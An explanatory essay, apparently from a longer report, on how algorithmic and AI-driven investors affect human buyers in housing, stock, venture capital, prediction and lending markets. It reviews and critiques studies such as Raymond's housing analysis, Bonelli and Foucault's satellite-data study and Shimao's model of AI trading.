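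*An Economic Evaluation of the Moneyball Hypothesis* (Hakes and Sauer, 2006) compared what baseball batters earned with what helped their teams win. On-base percentage measures how often a batter reaches base, including by walking, and slugging percentage measures how powerfully he hits. A point of on-base percentage contributed roughly twice as much to winning as a point of slugging, but in the early 2000s teams paid more for slugging. The Oakland Athletics used statistics to find players other teams undervalued, and won many games on a small payroll.

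Other teams then hired executives, some from Oakland, who used similar methods, and Michael Lewis described the strategy in his 2003 book *Moneyball*. In 2004, pay for on-base skill rose sharply and overtook pay for slugging. This corrected a mistake by bringing salaries more in line with the skills that won games.

The sharp rise appeared in a single season, just after a bestselling book had explained the idea to the public. Teams might have changed what they paid after reading the book, even without rivals bidding against them. Baseball was also an easier market for a model than housing, because public statistics record nearly everything a batter does at the plate. A team that relied on them faced much less risk from hidden defects than a company buying a house it had never visited.

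## Which assets do human buyers turn to?

Human investors seem to have bought about as many houses after digitization as before. Any effect of algorithmic competition on them should therefore show up in which houses they bought. The theory predicts a move towards houses that are hard to value from records, and Raymond found some evidence of this, though weaker than her summary suggests. Better evidence comes from the stock market, where fund managers gave up shares in firms they knew well after satellite data about those firms went on sale.

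### Sorting houses by a model's mistakes

Raymond measured predictability, meaning how closely a model can predict a house's price from recorded information alone. She built a model and looked at where its predictions were wrong. Counting the facts in each record wouldn't have worked, because the number of bedrooms is far more useful for predicting a price than the number of sheds.

She used boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts houses with a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the floor area exceeds 1,500 square feet, and predicts a price for each resulting group. In boosting, each new tree predicts the errors left by the trees before it, and the final prediction is the sum of all the trees' predictions. A penalty for complicated trees and large corrections stops the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. This method can capture how a little extra floor space may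 add a lot to the price in a crowded district and almost nothing in the countryside.

Raymond trained the model only on sales from before each county digitized, so algorithmic investors could not have influenced the prices. She held back a random 20% of these sales, predicted their prices and calculated the error:

error = actual price − predicted price

She then split the homes the model had underestimated into three equal groups by size of the error, and did the same with the homes it had overestimated.

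The direction of the model's error matters as well as its size. In the three-house example, people kept B, which the model underestimated, and algorithmic firms won A and C, where the model's estimate was higher than people would pay. Human investors will therefore probably buy a larger share of the assets the model underestimates than of those it overestimates.

Raymond reports that the model's predictions were within 10% of the actual price for roughly 90% of the held-back homes. If so, most homes even in the two extreme groups were fairly easy to value, because those groups contain a third of all homes and only about a tenth of predictions missed by more than 10%. But her county-by-county simulation had a mean squared error of 0.66 in the logarithm of price, which is surprisingly large for such an accurate method. The 10% may also refer to the logarithm of price, in which case a prediction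 could be wrong by a factor of three and still count as close.

### Where human investors gained ground

Raymond followed the held-back homes that sold more than once, a sample of about 195,000 sales. She compared homes with digitized records to homes in the same block group and year whose records were still on paper. The table shows the estimated effect of digitizing a home's record, with standard errors in brackets.

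| Model's prediction for the earlier sale | Change in human investors' share of purchases (percentage points) | Change in price (log points) |
|---|---|---|
| Far too low | +3.5 (1.0) | +3.7 (2.6) |
| Moderately too low | +1.2 (0.9) | +8.7 (2.5) |
| Slightly too low | +2.6 (0.9) | +5.9 (2.4) |
| Slightly too high | +2.0 (0.7) | +1.8 (2.2) |
| Moderately too high | +1.3 (0.6) | +2.5 (2.0) |
| Far too high | −1.8 (0.8) | +3.2 (2.5) |

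In her text, Raymond describes a rise of roughly 25% in the top row and a fall of about 25% in the bottom row. The fall fits the table, because human investors made 6.8% of the purchases in this sample and 1.8 points is about a quarter of that. But the rise of 3.5 points is about half of 6.8%. It would be a quarter only if human investors had already been buying around 14% of the homes in that group, twice their average share.

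Human investors' share fell only in the bottom row. It rose even among the homes that the model valued most accurately, and the 3.5-point rise in the top row is not statistically distinguishable from the 2.6-point rise where the prediction was slightly too low. The results are therefore better evidence that human investors moved away from homes priced below a model's estimate than that they turned to homes that are hard to value.

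Algorithmic investors' purchases don't closely match this retreat. These investors bought most heavily in the middle groups, where human investors gained share, and less where the prediction was far too high. They may have bid on many of the homes in the bottom row and lost to households, but the data don't include bids.

Raymond also reports that owner-occupiers bought more of the homes in the bottom row, and suggests that algorithmic firms had pushed them out of more predictable parts of the market. But in this sample, the shares of human investors and owner-occupiers add up to 100%, so a 1.8-point fall in the investors' share has to raise the owner-occupiers' share by 1.8 points. The result for owner-occupiers therefore isn't separate evidence.

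The sample, homes that sold twice within a dozen years, may also be unusual. A simple average of the six groups gives a rise of about 1.5 points in human investors' share, whereas in the full data digitized homes were, if anything, slightly less likely to go to a human investor. The sample includes many homes that somebody bought to renovate and resell, and investors may behave differently with those homes.

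### Did prices rise where algorithmic firms hardly bought?

Raymond writes in her introduction that the prices of hard-to-predict houses rose by 4%, but later writes that they rose by about 7 log points where the model's predictions were furthest below the actual price. The table supports the lower figure, with an estimate of 3.7 log points for that group, though the standard error is large enough that the true change could be zero. The 7 may come from an earlier version of the analysis, since no group in the table has that figure.

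Raymond uses this result to argue that algorithmic firms can raise prices even in parts of the market they ignore. This is reasonable in theory, since human investors who lose standard houses to them may bid up unusual ones. But the only clear price rises in the table are for homes that the model underestimated slightly or moderately, and algorithmic firms were more active there than in the top row.

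These estimates also don't fit the three-house example well. In that example, competition raised the prices of the houses that looked cheap to the model and left B's price unchanged, but in the table, prices rose more where the prediction was too low than where it was too high. The differences between groups are too imprecise to support or refute the example.

### When the model was right and the price was a fluke

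Each home's group depends on a single past sale, which may have been at an unusual price. Suppose the owner of a $200,000 house needs money urgently and sells it to a flipper for $160,000. The model correctly predicted $200,000, but the house still goes into the group where the prediction was far too high. The flipper later sells the house to a family for $200,000. The first buyer was an investor and the second was a household, so human investors' share fell without any competition from an algorithmic firm.

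The reverse can happen at the other extreme. If a family falls in love with a house and pays $230,000 for it, the next buyer is more likely to be an investor than the first was, simply because the first was a household. Flukes could therefore produce both the rise in the top row and the fall in the bottom row. Raymond compares sales from the same year, which should reduce this problem, but it could remain if some homes in the comparison were on their first recorded sale and others on their second. It would help to group homes by one sale and study only later sales, and to repeat the analysis with a made-up digitization date.

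Flukes are a poor explanation for the price rises, though. A home that sold for more than it was worth should sell for less the next time, so flukes should have lowered later prices in the top three rows. Flukes are more likely to explain the smaller rises in the bottom three rows, because a home that sold for too little will tend to sell for more the next time.

Other differences between the two groups of investors fit the idea of a human niche. The houses that human investors bought were older (42 years on average, compared with 22 for algorithmic investors) and less likely to have a garage (42%, compared with 81%). Human investors' heavy buying in Wilson County and iBuyers' avoidance of hard-to-price homes also fit this idea. This evidence shows that the two kinds of buyer chose different houses, but human investors may have preferred old houses long before they had algorithmic rivals.

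### Counting cars from space

Sam Walton, the founder of Walmart, used to fly over car parks and count the cars to see how his shops were doing, according to *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*. Investors can also learn about a retailer by counting cars, and a fund manager who lives near its shops has an advantage over one who doesn't.

A company called RS Metrics used satellite images to track the car parks of more than 65,000 American shops, and sold the data. It began covering 48 listed retailers at different times between 2009 and 2017. Bonelli and Foucault (2024), in *Displaced by Big Data?*, used these start dates to study what happens to fund managers when part of their expertise becomes data that others can buy. They followed about 4,000 actively managed funds from 2009 to 2020, and compared each fund's success with shares in covered retailers to its success with its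 other shares in the same quarter.

They measured a fund's success with a particular share like this:

picking = 100 × (w − m) × (R − β · M)

Here w is the share's weight in the fund, m is its weight in the whole stock market, and R and M are the returns of the share and the market over the following period. β measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market. Suppose a fund has 3% of its money in a retailer that makes up 1% of the market, and β is 1. If the retailer's shares rise 15% while the market rises 5%, the fund scores 100 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2. Holding extra shares in the retailer has added 0.2 percentage points to the fund's return.

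After a share became covered, funds' average score for it over a one-year horizon fell by about 0.11 percentage points. For a fund of average size, with $1.5 billion, that is a loss of about $1.6 million a year from a single share. Funds had previously done better with these retailers than with other shares by a similar margin, so they lost roughly their whole advantage. Their scores began to fall only once coverage started, were lowest about a year later and had not recovered after four years.

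Results fell most at the funds with the most expertise. The fall was 10 to 20 times larger for funds that specialised in the retailers' industries than for other funds, and four to five times larger for funds based near a retailer's headquarters or its main cluster of shops. Funds that had been below average at picking a covered share had little to lose, and Bonelli and Foucault detected no change in their results. Local managers could still see the car parks as well as before, but others were now trading on the same information.

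### Where the fund managers went

Many managers sold some or all of their holdings. On average, 57 funds held each covered share, and that number fell by 11, or about 20%. The covered shares also ranked lower among the holdings of the funds that kept them, especially in local and specialised funds.

Meanwhile, the number of funds holding uncovered shares in the same industry or city rose by roughly 10%. Bonelli and Foucault interpret this as managers moving to companies where their knowledge was still valuable. That is plausible, but they defined industries broadly, so specialists in a covered retailer might have known little about some of its "peers". They also don't show that the funds did well with these shares.

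The growth of online shopping could be another reason funds sold retailers with large car parks, and it could also have made these companies harder to judge. To account for this, Bonelli and Foucault compared different funds holding the same share in the same quarter, since trouble at the retailer should affect them all. The experts' scores still fell more than the other funds' scores. This is convincing evidence of the loss of skill, but the 20% fall in the number of funds comes from comparing different shares, so online shopping could explain some of it.

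This is still stronger evidence than the housing results that people change what they buy, because Bonelli and Foucault could observe the same manager holding the same share before and after the data went on sale, and could measure how good that manager had been. They couldn't see which funds bought the data, so as a rough test they searched funds' prospectuses for phrases such as "quantitative stock selection". They found that the funds most likely to use such data generally lost less.

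Some people leave the market instead of moving within it. Bonelli and Foucault cite research by Grennan and Michaely, who found that analysts covering companies discussed heavily on social media were more likely than other analysts to switch to less-discussed companies or quit the profession. Studies based only on what the remaining people buy will omit those who left.

New data can also help an expert who knows something the data doesn't cover. Suppose a retailer's profits depend on its current sales and on whether a new line of business will succeed. A manager who is good at judging new businesses may hesitate to buy because current sales are uncertain. If other investors' use of satellite data makes the share price reflect current sales, the manager can bet more confidently on the new business. Bonelli and Foucault show in a theoretical model that such a manager's profits could rise. Their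 results suggest that car counts mostly duplicated what experts already knew, but other data might not.

### Do the average returns settle it?

If people retreat to the assets they judge best, it is harder to tell from average returns whether people or models invest better. CFA Institute's *Bridging the Fundamental Quant Divide* (2022) describes two comparisons. Simona Abis, in *Man vs. Machine*, studied American share funds from 2000 to 2017 and concluded that quantitative funds, which choose shares with models, outperformed discretionary funds, whose managers rely on judgment. Campbell Harvey and colleagues compared hedge funds from 1996 to 2014 and found very little difference between the two approaches.

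People and models can earn the same average return even if their skill differs greatly on particular shares. Suppose models earn 2 points more than people on large companies, and people earn 2 points more than models on small, obscure ones. If each group invests only where it does better, their averages could be the same. Any gap between the averages would then depend on how profitable the two parts of the market were, and would be little evidence of how a manager and a model would compare if they valued the same company.

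Quantitative funds also held only about 7% of the assets in active mutual funds, according to Bonelli and Foucault, who cite Abis. Discretionary managers therefore still had most of the market to choose from, and a 20% fall in the number of funds holding 48 retailers doesn't mean that human judgment was disappearing from fund management.

### Startups unlike any in the data

Venture capital firms invest in young companies, which have short track records and sometimes no close precedent. Bocconi University reports that dozens of these firms have adopted AI tools for screening startups. *Data-driven Investors* (Bonelli, 2023) found that adopters became better at screening startups similar to those in historical data and shifted their investments towards them. Adopters also became less likely to finance the innovative startups that achieve rare major success. In an earlier version, Bonelli described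 the improvement in screening more specifically as avoiding more failures among familiar types of business.

This leaves an opening for investors who rely on judgment, because one very successful company can pay for many failures. But Bonelli's result covers only the firms that adopted the tools, so it does not show whether their rivals financed the unusual startups or whether those startups went without money. The second outcome would be worse for innovation and would mean that human investors had not moved into the niche.

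Geographic evidence in *Breaking Network Barriers in the Era of Data-Driven Venture Capitalists* (Crumling, 2024) seems to point the other way. Traditional venture capitalists find companies through their professional networks, so they can overlook a good startup in a city where they know nobody. A data tool can find any startup with a digital presence. After a data-driven firm made its first investment in a neglected region, other venture activity there rose by roughly 10 to 30%, according to a summary published by ECGI, a research network on corporate governance. More investors arrived, and more startups received venture capital for the first time.

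The two studies are compatible, because a startup can have a familiar business in an unfamiliar place. A company selling accounting software from a small city resembles many earlier companies, and its only disadvantage is that investors haven't met the founder. A lack of contacts and local knowledge had limited human investors in the region, and they followed the data-driven firm there instead of retreating.

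### Can people keep their niche?

The human niche depends partly on what the records leave out, and photographs, text and sensors keep filling in what is missing. In the three-house example, two competing algorithmic firms paid only $185,000 for A, which was worth $200,000, because they couldn't distinguish it from C, which was damp. Suppose photographs now reveal the damp. C's price falls back to $170,000, and the firms bid A up to its full value. People can buy C at a fair price again, but A becomes even harder for them to buy.

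People still buy B as long as the data don't show its quiet garden. Firms still can't tell B from A, so any bid high enough to win B would also mean overpaying for A. Once the data include defects, firms can safely bid on ordinary houses that people undervalue, but houses with hidden merits still go to people until the data include those merits too.

Raymond's photographs added little to what the records explained about prices, but a firm with current pictures and better software could probably learn more. Much of the remaining variation in prices may also be luck in the bidding, which no amount of data would remove.

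More information about each asset doesn't help a model much if there are too few similar assets to learn from. A converted water mill might have excellent photographs, a full survey and noise readings from every room, but a model trained on suburban houses would still have little basis for pricing it. The same is true of a startup with a new kind of business. People may judge such cases badly too, but the model loses its usual advantage of having learned from thousands of examples. Bonelli and Foucault cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which human forecasts beat machine forecasts when institutional knowledge mattered, as with companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets.

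The cost of data protects other parts of the niche. Only a company's size reliably predicted whether RS Metrics covered it, perhaps because more customers will pay for data about a large company. Satellites also can't see underground car parks. The data were so expensive that the typical buyers were a few hedge funds, according to *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, and mutual fund managers had not widely adopted them. This protection will weaken as data and software get cheaper, so a niche that exists only because nobody has collected the data is much less secure than one that exists because there are no comparable cases.

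Raymond suggests that algorithmic buyers could also encourage builders to produce more uniform houses, which models can value easily. She found no change in the number of new homes during her study, but didn't test whether their design changed. If new houses became more uniform, the niche for people who understand unusual houses would shrink as a share of the market, even if models got no better at valuing those houses.

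Language models could make information in listings, company reports and news easier to use. In *The Disappearing Edge* (2025), an article summarised by Alpha Architect, Fabozzi, Chin and colleagues argue that the advantage of discretionary fund managers is shifting rather than disappearing. That fits the move to uncovered shares, but showing which assets managers turn to when their rivals start using language models would take a study like Bonelli and Foucault's.

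People can use these tools too, so the niche may outlast the division between human and algorithmic buyers. A contractor who has seen the damp and can also check a model's estimate has more information than a distant company or a neighbour relying on instinct. The investors most at risk are those whose expertise consists of facts that others can now buy, such as the local fund managers' knowledge of car parks.

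## What happens to investors who trade against better algorithms?

Many of the fund managers whose knowledge of car parks lost its value moved their investments to other companies. Investors who keep trading against better-equipped rivals can lose money to them, but can also learn from the prices the rivals' trades produce, which everyone on an exchange sees. In theory, wider use of AI makes prices more useful to people with simple tools but less informative about new facts. Studies of stock markets have found that fast algorithms often reduce trading costs, though they may also discourage research. On prediction markets, a small group of accounts, many of them apparently automated, takes most of the profits.

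Investors can learn from share trades faster than home buyers can learn from house sales. The price of a trade on an exchange is public almost immediately, and a company's ordinary shares are identical. A house's sale price can take weeks to reach the public records, and other buyers are looking at different houses. Suppose an algorithm works out from published reports that a share is worth $52, and an investor who hasn't read them sells it a share for $50. The algorithm keeps buying until the price reaches $51.50. The investor has lost $2 on the share but now has a better idea of what any shares they still own are worth.

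Stock investors also lack a niche that housing investors have. A local investor can look for the one unusual house on a street of standard ones, but all Walmart shares are the same. Someone who can't value Walmart better than the algorithms needs information the algorithms lack, or has to trade in another company.

### Why prices can't reveal everything

In 1980, Grossman and Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that a market can't be in equilibrium if information is costly and prices reveal all of it. If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, nobody would pay to become informed, because anyone could get the same information from the price for free. But if nobody was informed, prices would reveal nothing, and somebody could profit by becoming informed.

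In their model, a share pays u = θ + ε. Traders can learn θ by paying a cost c, and nobody can foresee ε. Traders who don't pay see only the price P. A high price might mean that θ is high, but it might also mean that few shares happen to be for sale. This uncertainty protects the informed traders' profits. More traders pay for the information until doing so is no better than relying on the price. At that point

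Var(u | P) / Var(u | θ) = e^(2ac)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty left after seeing the price with the uncertainty left after learning θ. If ac is 0.1, the uninformed traders face about 22% more uncertainty than the informed ones. If the cost halves, the gap shrinks to about 11%. Cheaper information therefore makes prices more revealing, but the gap closes completely only if information is free.

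In this model, more random buying and selling hides informed trades, which makes information more profitable. More traders then pay for it, until prices are as informative as before. Grossman and Stiglitz proved these results only for one convenient set of assumptions about risk and probability, and offered them as conjectures for markets in general.

The model has only one kind of information for investors to buy. Investors in real markets combine public records, which software can analyse, with things they have found out for themselves. Better software makes only some of this information cheaper, so it may not make prices more revealing in every respect.

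### How better analysis weakens private clues

*The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) studies investors who can all read the same public record of past prices, payouts and economic statistics. Some have software that extracts more information from it. Each investor also has a private clue, such as a supplier's remark about unexpectedly strong orders.

Suppose an investor uses simple analysis of public records to estimate a company's sales at $100 million, with a standard error of $10 million. A visit to a supplier suggests $110 million, with the same standard error. The investor weights the two estimates equally and forecasts $105 million. Better software then cuts the standard error of the first estimate to $5 million without changing the estimate itself. The investor should now give it four times as much weight as the supplier estimate, which then raises the forecast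 by $2 million, to $102 million, instead of by $5 million.

A more accurate forecast also makes the investor willing to take larger positions, which works in the opposite direction. Shimao combines the two effects in a formula:

response to a private clue = β / (γ · v)

β is how far the clue moves the forecast, γ is the investor's dislike of risk and v is the variance of whatever the forecast can't predict. In the sales example, β falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If the share's payoff depended only on sales, v would fall in the same proportion, from 50 to 20, and the investor would trade on the clue as heavily as before. But payoffs also depend on events nobody can foresee, such as a strike. If these add 100 to the variance, v falls only from 150 to 120, and the investor trades half as heavily on the clue.

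When investors trade less on their clues, the price reflects less of what they know. The investors in the model receive their clues for free and just make less use of them, so this can happen even if nobody stops visiting suppliers.

### What the price still tells people

Shimao calculated the size of these effects in an artificial market with two groups of investors. Both groups start with a simple forecasting method that uses only the latest economic statistics. The first group, 55% of the market, then adds prices, payouts and statistics from three earlier rounds, while the second group keeps the simple method. Investors then retrain by refitting their forecasting methods to the prices the new market produces.

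In the table of results, precision is one divided by the variance of the error in what the price reveals about private clues. The two observers in the next rows don't trade. One can analyse only the latest statistics, while the other can also use the three earlier rounds.

| Measure | Before the upgrade | After the upgrade, before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of new information in the price | 2.47 | 2.26 | 2.07 |
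| Reduction in the limited observer's error variance from seeing the price | 51% | 66% | 62% |
| Reduction in the advanced observer's error variance from seeing the price | 30% | 28% | 27% |
| Gain to one more investor from upgrading (model units) | 0.0233 | 0.0061 | 0.0102 |

The limited observer gains because the price now contains some of the upgraded investors' analysis. The advanced observer can already do that analysis and uses the price mainly to learn about private clues, but the price now contains less information about them. On Shimao's logarithmic measure of information, the limited observer learns about 36% more from the price and the advanced observer about 13% less.

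Nearly all of the further fall in precision during retraining comes from investors who never upgraded. If only they retrain, precision falls to 1.99, but if only the upgraded investors do, it stays at about 2.27. This is probably because the price has become a better guide for investors with simple tools, so they rely on it more and on their own clues less. In this example they also have the more accurate clues, so the market loses some of its best private information.

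The gain from upgrading falls by more than half, because the price already reflects part of what the better software would find. In a separate experiment, in which neural networks learned from the market's history and traded, the gain fell by 44%. That figure is an average of only three training runs, and the networks were still changing their trading rules when the experiment ended. These figures leave out the cost of the software, but they suggest that some investors could reasonably decide not to buy it even if most of their rivals had.

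The limited observer gains knowledge, which doesn't necessarily mean a trading profit. The model also can't show whether non-adopters would eventually run out of money, because the amount its investors put at risk doesn't depend on their wealth. In the betting markets that Easley and colleagues analysed, investors do stake their wealth, so weaker learners could be driven out.

### How much of this is proved, and how much is observed?

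Shimao proves that an upgrade initially makes investors trade less on their clues if the clues are about the same thing that determines the payoff. Shimao also proves that the loss of new information, the limited observer's gain and the fall in the value of upgrading can all occur together in one simple market where only a few investors have upgraded, and in markets close to it.

The figures in the table are calculated from one set of assumptions. Shimao tried 180 variations and found all three effects in each of the 147 that reached a verified equilibrium. This makes the result less likely to depend on the particular numbers chosen, but all the variations share the same basic design.

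Shimao used data from real companies to test a narrower idea, that market prices help a simple forecaster more than a sophisticated one. Two models predicted how far companies' quarterly earnings would differ from analysts' forecasts. The simple model used 14 facts about each company, while the richer one used 54, including a longer history, and could find more complicated patterns. Across 58,807 predictions for 2018 to 2025, giving both models the latest share price, the company's total market value and the past month's return reduced the simple model's mean squared error by 0.60% and the richer model's by 0.14%.

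The difference is statistically clear but small, and the way the models were set up may explain part of it. The richer model already included the previous month's share price, while the simple one included last month's total market value but no share price, so the latest price was bound to add more new information to the simple model. More importantly, the data don't record which investors used AI or what private information they had, so they can't show whether AI has reduced the amount of new information in real share prices.

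Shimao also gave two language models the same anonymous financial data and a made-up private estimate of a company's next earnings. Across 50 cases in which the data included past share returns, the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, changed its forecast about 6% less in response to the estimate than GPT-5.2 did. This fits the idea that private information adds less when the analysis is better. But the two models differ in many ways, and neither was trading.

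### Did earlier algorithms discourage research?

Older trading algorithms provide more direct evidence about prices, although many relied on speed rather than better analysis of company reports. *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?* (Weller, 2018) examined 54,879 stock-quarters, each covering one company's shares over three months. Where algorithmic trading was one standard deviation higher, share prices contained 9% to 13% less information ahead of scheduled company announcements, and the effect appeared up to a month beforehand.

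The explanation resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's. Suppose an analyst spends $50,000 on research and finds that a share is worth $1 more than its price. Buying 100,000 shares at the old price would earn $100,000. But if algorithms detect the first few purchases and push the price up, the analyst might make only $40,000, and the research is no longer worth doing. Prices then adjust faster to each discovery, but analysts make fewer of them.

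This differs from Shimao's mechanism, in which people still have their clues but trade on them less. The two could operate together, and each would make prices less informative. A correlation alone can't establish either, because companies that attract a lot of algorithmic trading may differ from others in ways that affect how much investors learn about them.

Lee and Watts studied what happens when algorithms lose some of their advantage. *Tick Size Tolls* (2018) explains why making share prices move in larger steps should reduce the value of being faster than human traders. In a later version, they concluded that algorithmic trading before earnings announcements makes prices less informative because investors gather less private information. This supports Weller's interpretation, though larger price steps also make trading more expensive, which alone could change investors' behaviour.

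### What investors pay to trade

Algorithms also affect the cost of each trade. If dealers will buy a share at $20.00 and sell it at $20.02, somebody who buys 100 shares and immediately sells them loses $2. The 2-cent gap, called the bid-ask spread, pays dealers for the risk of trading with somebody better informed. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers place and cancel orders within fractions of a second, now do much of this dealing.

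An early study by Kirilenko, Brogaard and Baron, reported by Marketplace (2012), suggested that small investors were losing money to trading algorithms. In futures contracts linked to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, small traders lost an average of $5.05 per trade. But the algorithms didn't necessarily cause these losses, because human dealers charged for their services too. To measure the algorithms' effect, we need to know what investors would have paid without them.

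In April 2012, Canada's regulator began charging traders for the electronic messages they sent, which mostly affected high-frequency traders because they constantly place and cancel orders. The number of trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30%. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that spreads rose by 9%. Institutions such as pension funds paid more to trade at the prices on offer, while individuals trading for themselves paid about the same.

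The results for retail investors changed when Malinova and colleagues revised the paper in 2018. In the later version, they report that spreads rose by 13% and that retail investors paid 9% larger spreads. For institutions trading at the prices on offer, the cost, measured by how much worse their final price was than the price when they decided to trade, rose by almost 29%. Both versions suggest that high-frequency traders had been making trading cheaper, but the benefit to small investors is less certain because it appears in only one version.

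Large investors face a risk from fast traders that small investors don't. Menkveld (2015) explains in *High-Frequency Trading around Large Institutional Orders* that a retail investor can usually buy everything at the best price on offer, so a narrower spread is a clear gain. A pension fund that wants a million shares has to buy them in many small pieces, and it needs other traders to keep selling to it as it buys. If fast traders recognise the pattern and start buying too, the price rises before the fund has finished, which can cost the fund far more than it saves on the spread.

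Which effect is larger seems to depend on the algorithm. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Putniņš and Barbara, 2020) used regulators' records that identified individual traders. One group of algorithmic traders doubled institutions' trading costs, and another offset much of the increase. An average over all algorithms would hide most of this difference. The difference also helps explain why institutions' costs could rise in Canada when high-frequency trading fell, even though some high-frequency traders may have been harming institutions.

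### People and programs in the laboratory

In a 2001 experiment, Das and colleagues at IBM put people and trading programs in the same auctions. They assigned each participant a private limit for buying or selling, so they could calculate the gain from every trade. The programs earned more than the people. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe a similar pattern in their review of such experiments, where trading programs can make markets more efficient but may leave human traders worse off.

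People also change their behaviour when they think they are trading against programs. In many laboratory markets, people bid the price of an asset well above the total it can be expected to pay, hoping to resell it for even more. Farjam and Kirchkamp found in 2018 that these bubbles were smaller when people expected algorithmic traders to take part. People may be less willing to pay an inflated price because they doubt a program would buy the asset from them for more. Expecting algorithms to trade could therefore bring prices closer to an asset's value, even if no algorithm does.

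People don't always make better decisions when they know about the programs. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite a study of a cryptocurrency market in which people rushed to buy after a program had bought. They also describe online auctions in which first-time bidders who lost to a program's last-second bid were less likely to return. Bidding so late gained the programs' owners little or nothing.

The effect on prices also depends on the type of program. Programs that exploit price differences make prices more accurate, but Tsvetkova and colleagues report that programs placing random bids did not, and neither did some that tried to learn from past trades. Results for one kind of program may therefore not apply to others, including the language models that investors can now use.

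A newer experiment, *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), compared markets that each contained 20 copies of the same language model with 19 markets of human traders. The models did not trade like people. Because the models and people traded in separate markets, the experiment can't show which would earn more in a shared market, or how people would react to knowing that language models were taking part.

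### Who wins on prediction markets?

Prediction markets now provide a large test of this question with real money. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Before fees, every dollar one trader wins comes from another trader. Polymarket, the largest of these markets by trading volume, publishes its trades, so outsiders can work out how much each account has made.

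Bloomberg News analysed every Polymarket account active since the start of 2025, in a report carried by The Edge Singapore. More than 100,000 accounts had lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as had made that much. A tiny group that appeared automated took most of the profits, and everyone else lost a combined $131 million. These apparent bots made up 5% of accounts and 75% of trading volume, according to BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*.

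Analysts infer which accounts are automated from how they trade, so nobody knows for certain. In markets that settle after five minutes, the data company Dune counted 6,189 bot accounts, which averaged about 9,000 trades each, and 43,898 casual accounts, which averaged about four. But Dune warns that some apps let people bet with a single tap, producing a stream of small, frequent trades that looks just like automation. Some of the accounts counted as bots therefore belong to people using these apps.

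Ordinary users have also lost about half a billion dollars on Kalshi, a licensed American prediction market, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026). The think tank argues that most users end up betting against professional traders and that ordinary users often lose more than they would in traditional gambling.

Profits would be somewhat concentrated even without algorithms, because a few accounts bet far more than the rest and would have most of the winnings even if everybody were guessing. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* describes research in which the top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits from bets on the November 2026 elections, about $23 million. That research didn't separate programs from people, so it provides little evidence of how much automation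 contributed.

### Profits without better predictions

The winning programs may profit from mismatched prices rather than better predictions. If a "yes" contract costs 46 cents and the matching "no" contract costs 51 cents, a trader can buy both for 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. A program can search thousands of markets for such pairs much faster than a person. A 2025 study described by DL News found that traders had made almost $40 million this way on Polymarket. The three most successful accounts made $4.2 million from about 10,200 bets in a year.

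How people place their orders also matters. A market order accepts the best price on offer, while a limit order names a price and waits for somebody to accept it. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, examined 588 million Polymarket trades and found that successful traders mostly used limit orders, while unsuccessful ones used market orders. Waiting is easier for a program, which can watch the market all day and change its price when news arrives. A person who leaves a limit order open overnight risks having a better-informed trader accept it.

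People who trade on Kalshi also make the predictable mistake of paying too much for unlikely outcomes. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, found this even though Kalshi's prices are informative and become more accurate as a market approaches its close. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, studied 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that traders bet too often on "yes" in markets where the answer was usually "no". The professionals who take the other side of these bets make enough from them to cover their losses to people with inside information.

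Suppose people pay 8 cents for contracts that are worth 5 cents on average. A professional who sells them makes an average of 3 cents on each. If an insider who knows the event will happen buys one at the same price, the professional loses 92 cents, which is the profit on about 31 ordinary contracts. The profit from people who overpay can cover such losses, just as algorithmic firms in the three-house example could afford to buy some damp houses because people undervalued others.

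Trading by algorithm does not guarantee a profit. *Prediction Arena* (2026) describes a test in which AI models traded with real money for a month in early 2026. They lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi but only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the markets. The loss on Polymarket may have been smaller because the models chose well or because prices there were more favourable. The test was short, and developers have released stronger models since.

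Statistical election models had an advantage only where they faced little competition. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) calculated what an investor would have earned by trading on several models' forecasts. None would have made money against Kalshi's prices in the presidential contests, where people traded more than $200 million. One model clearly beat the market in individual U.S. House races, but those contracts were only six days old and made up less than a thousandth of Kalshi's election trading. An investor with a good model could therefore have found mispriced House contracts, but would have had very few people to trade with.

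## What happens to borrowers and rival lenders when one lender predicts default better?

Unlike shares in one company, loans differ in value because some borrowers are more likely to repay than others. A borrower who accepts a bank's offer may be someone a better-informed lender refused or wanted to charge more. In theory, every borrower can pay more when one lender becomes much better than its rivals at predicting default (failure to repay). If several lenders improve together, safe borrowers pay less and risky ones pay more. Evidence from real lenders is mixed. Brazilian banks cut their average rates when they faced more competition from online lenders, but those lenders also had lighter regulation and no branches to pay for, so better prediction may not have been the main reason.

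### Safe and risky applicants

Suppose a bank and an online lender both offer one-year loans of $100. Half of the applicants are safe, with a 2% chance of default, and half are risky, with a 10% chance. If borrowers who default repay nothing and the lenders have no other costs, a lender breaks even at an interest rate of

r = p / (1 − p)

where p is the share of its borrowers who default. When neither lender can tell the applicants apart, each has to cover a default rate of 6%, and competition brings the rate down to 6.4% for everybody.

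Now the online lender builds a model that identifies every safe applicant. It offers them 6.3%, and they all accept. The bank gets only risky applicants, and at 6.4% it loses more than $4 on each loan. It has to charge 11.1% to cover their 10% default rate, or stop lending. Unlike an iBuyer, which is mainly at risk from what the seller knows, the bank can also lose money because of what its rival knows.

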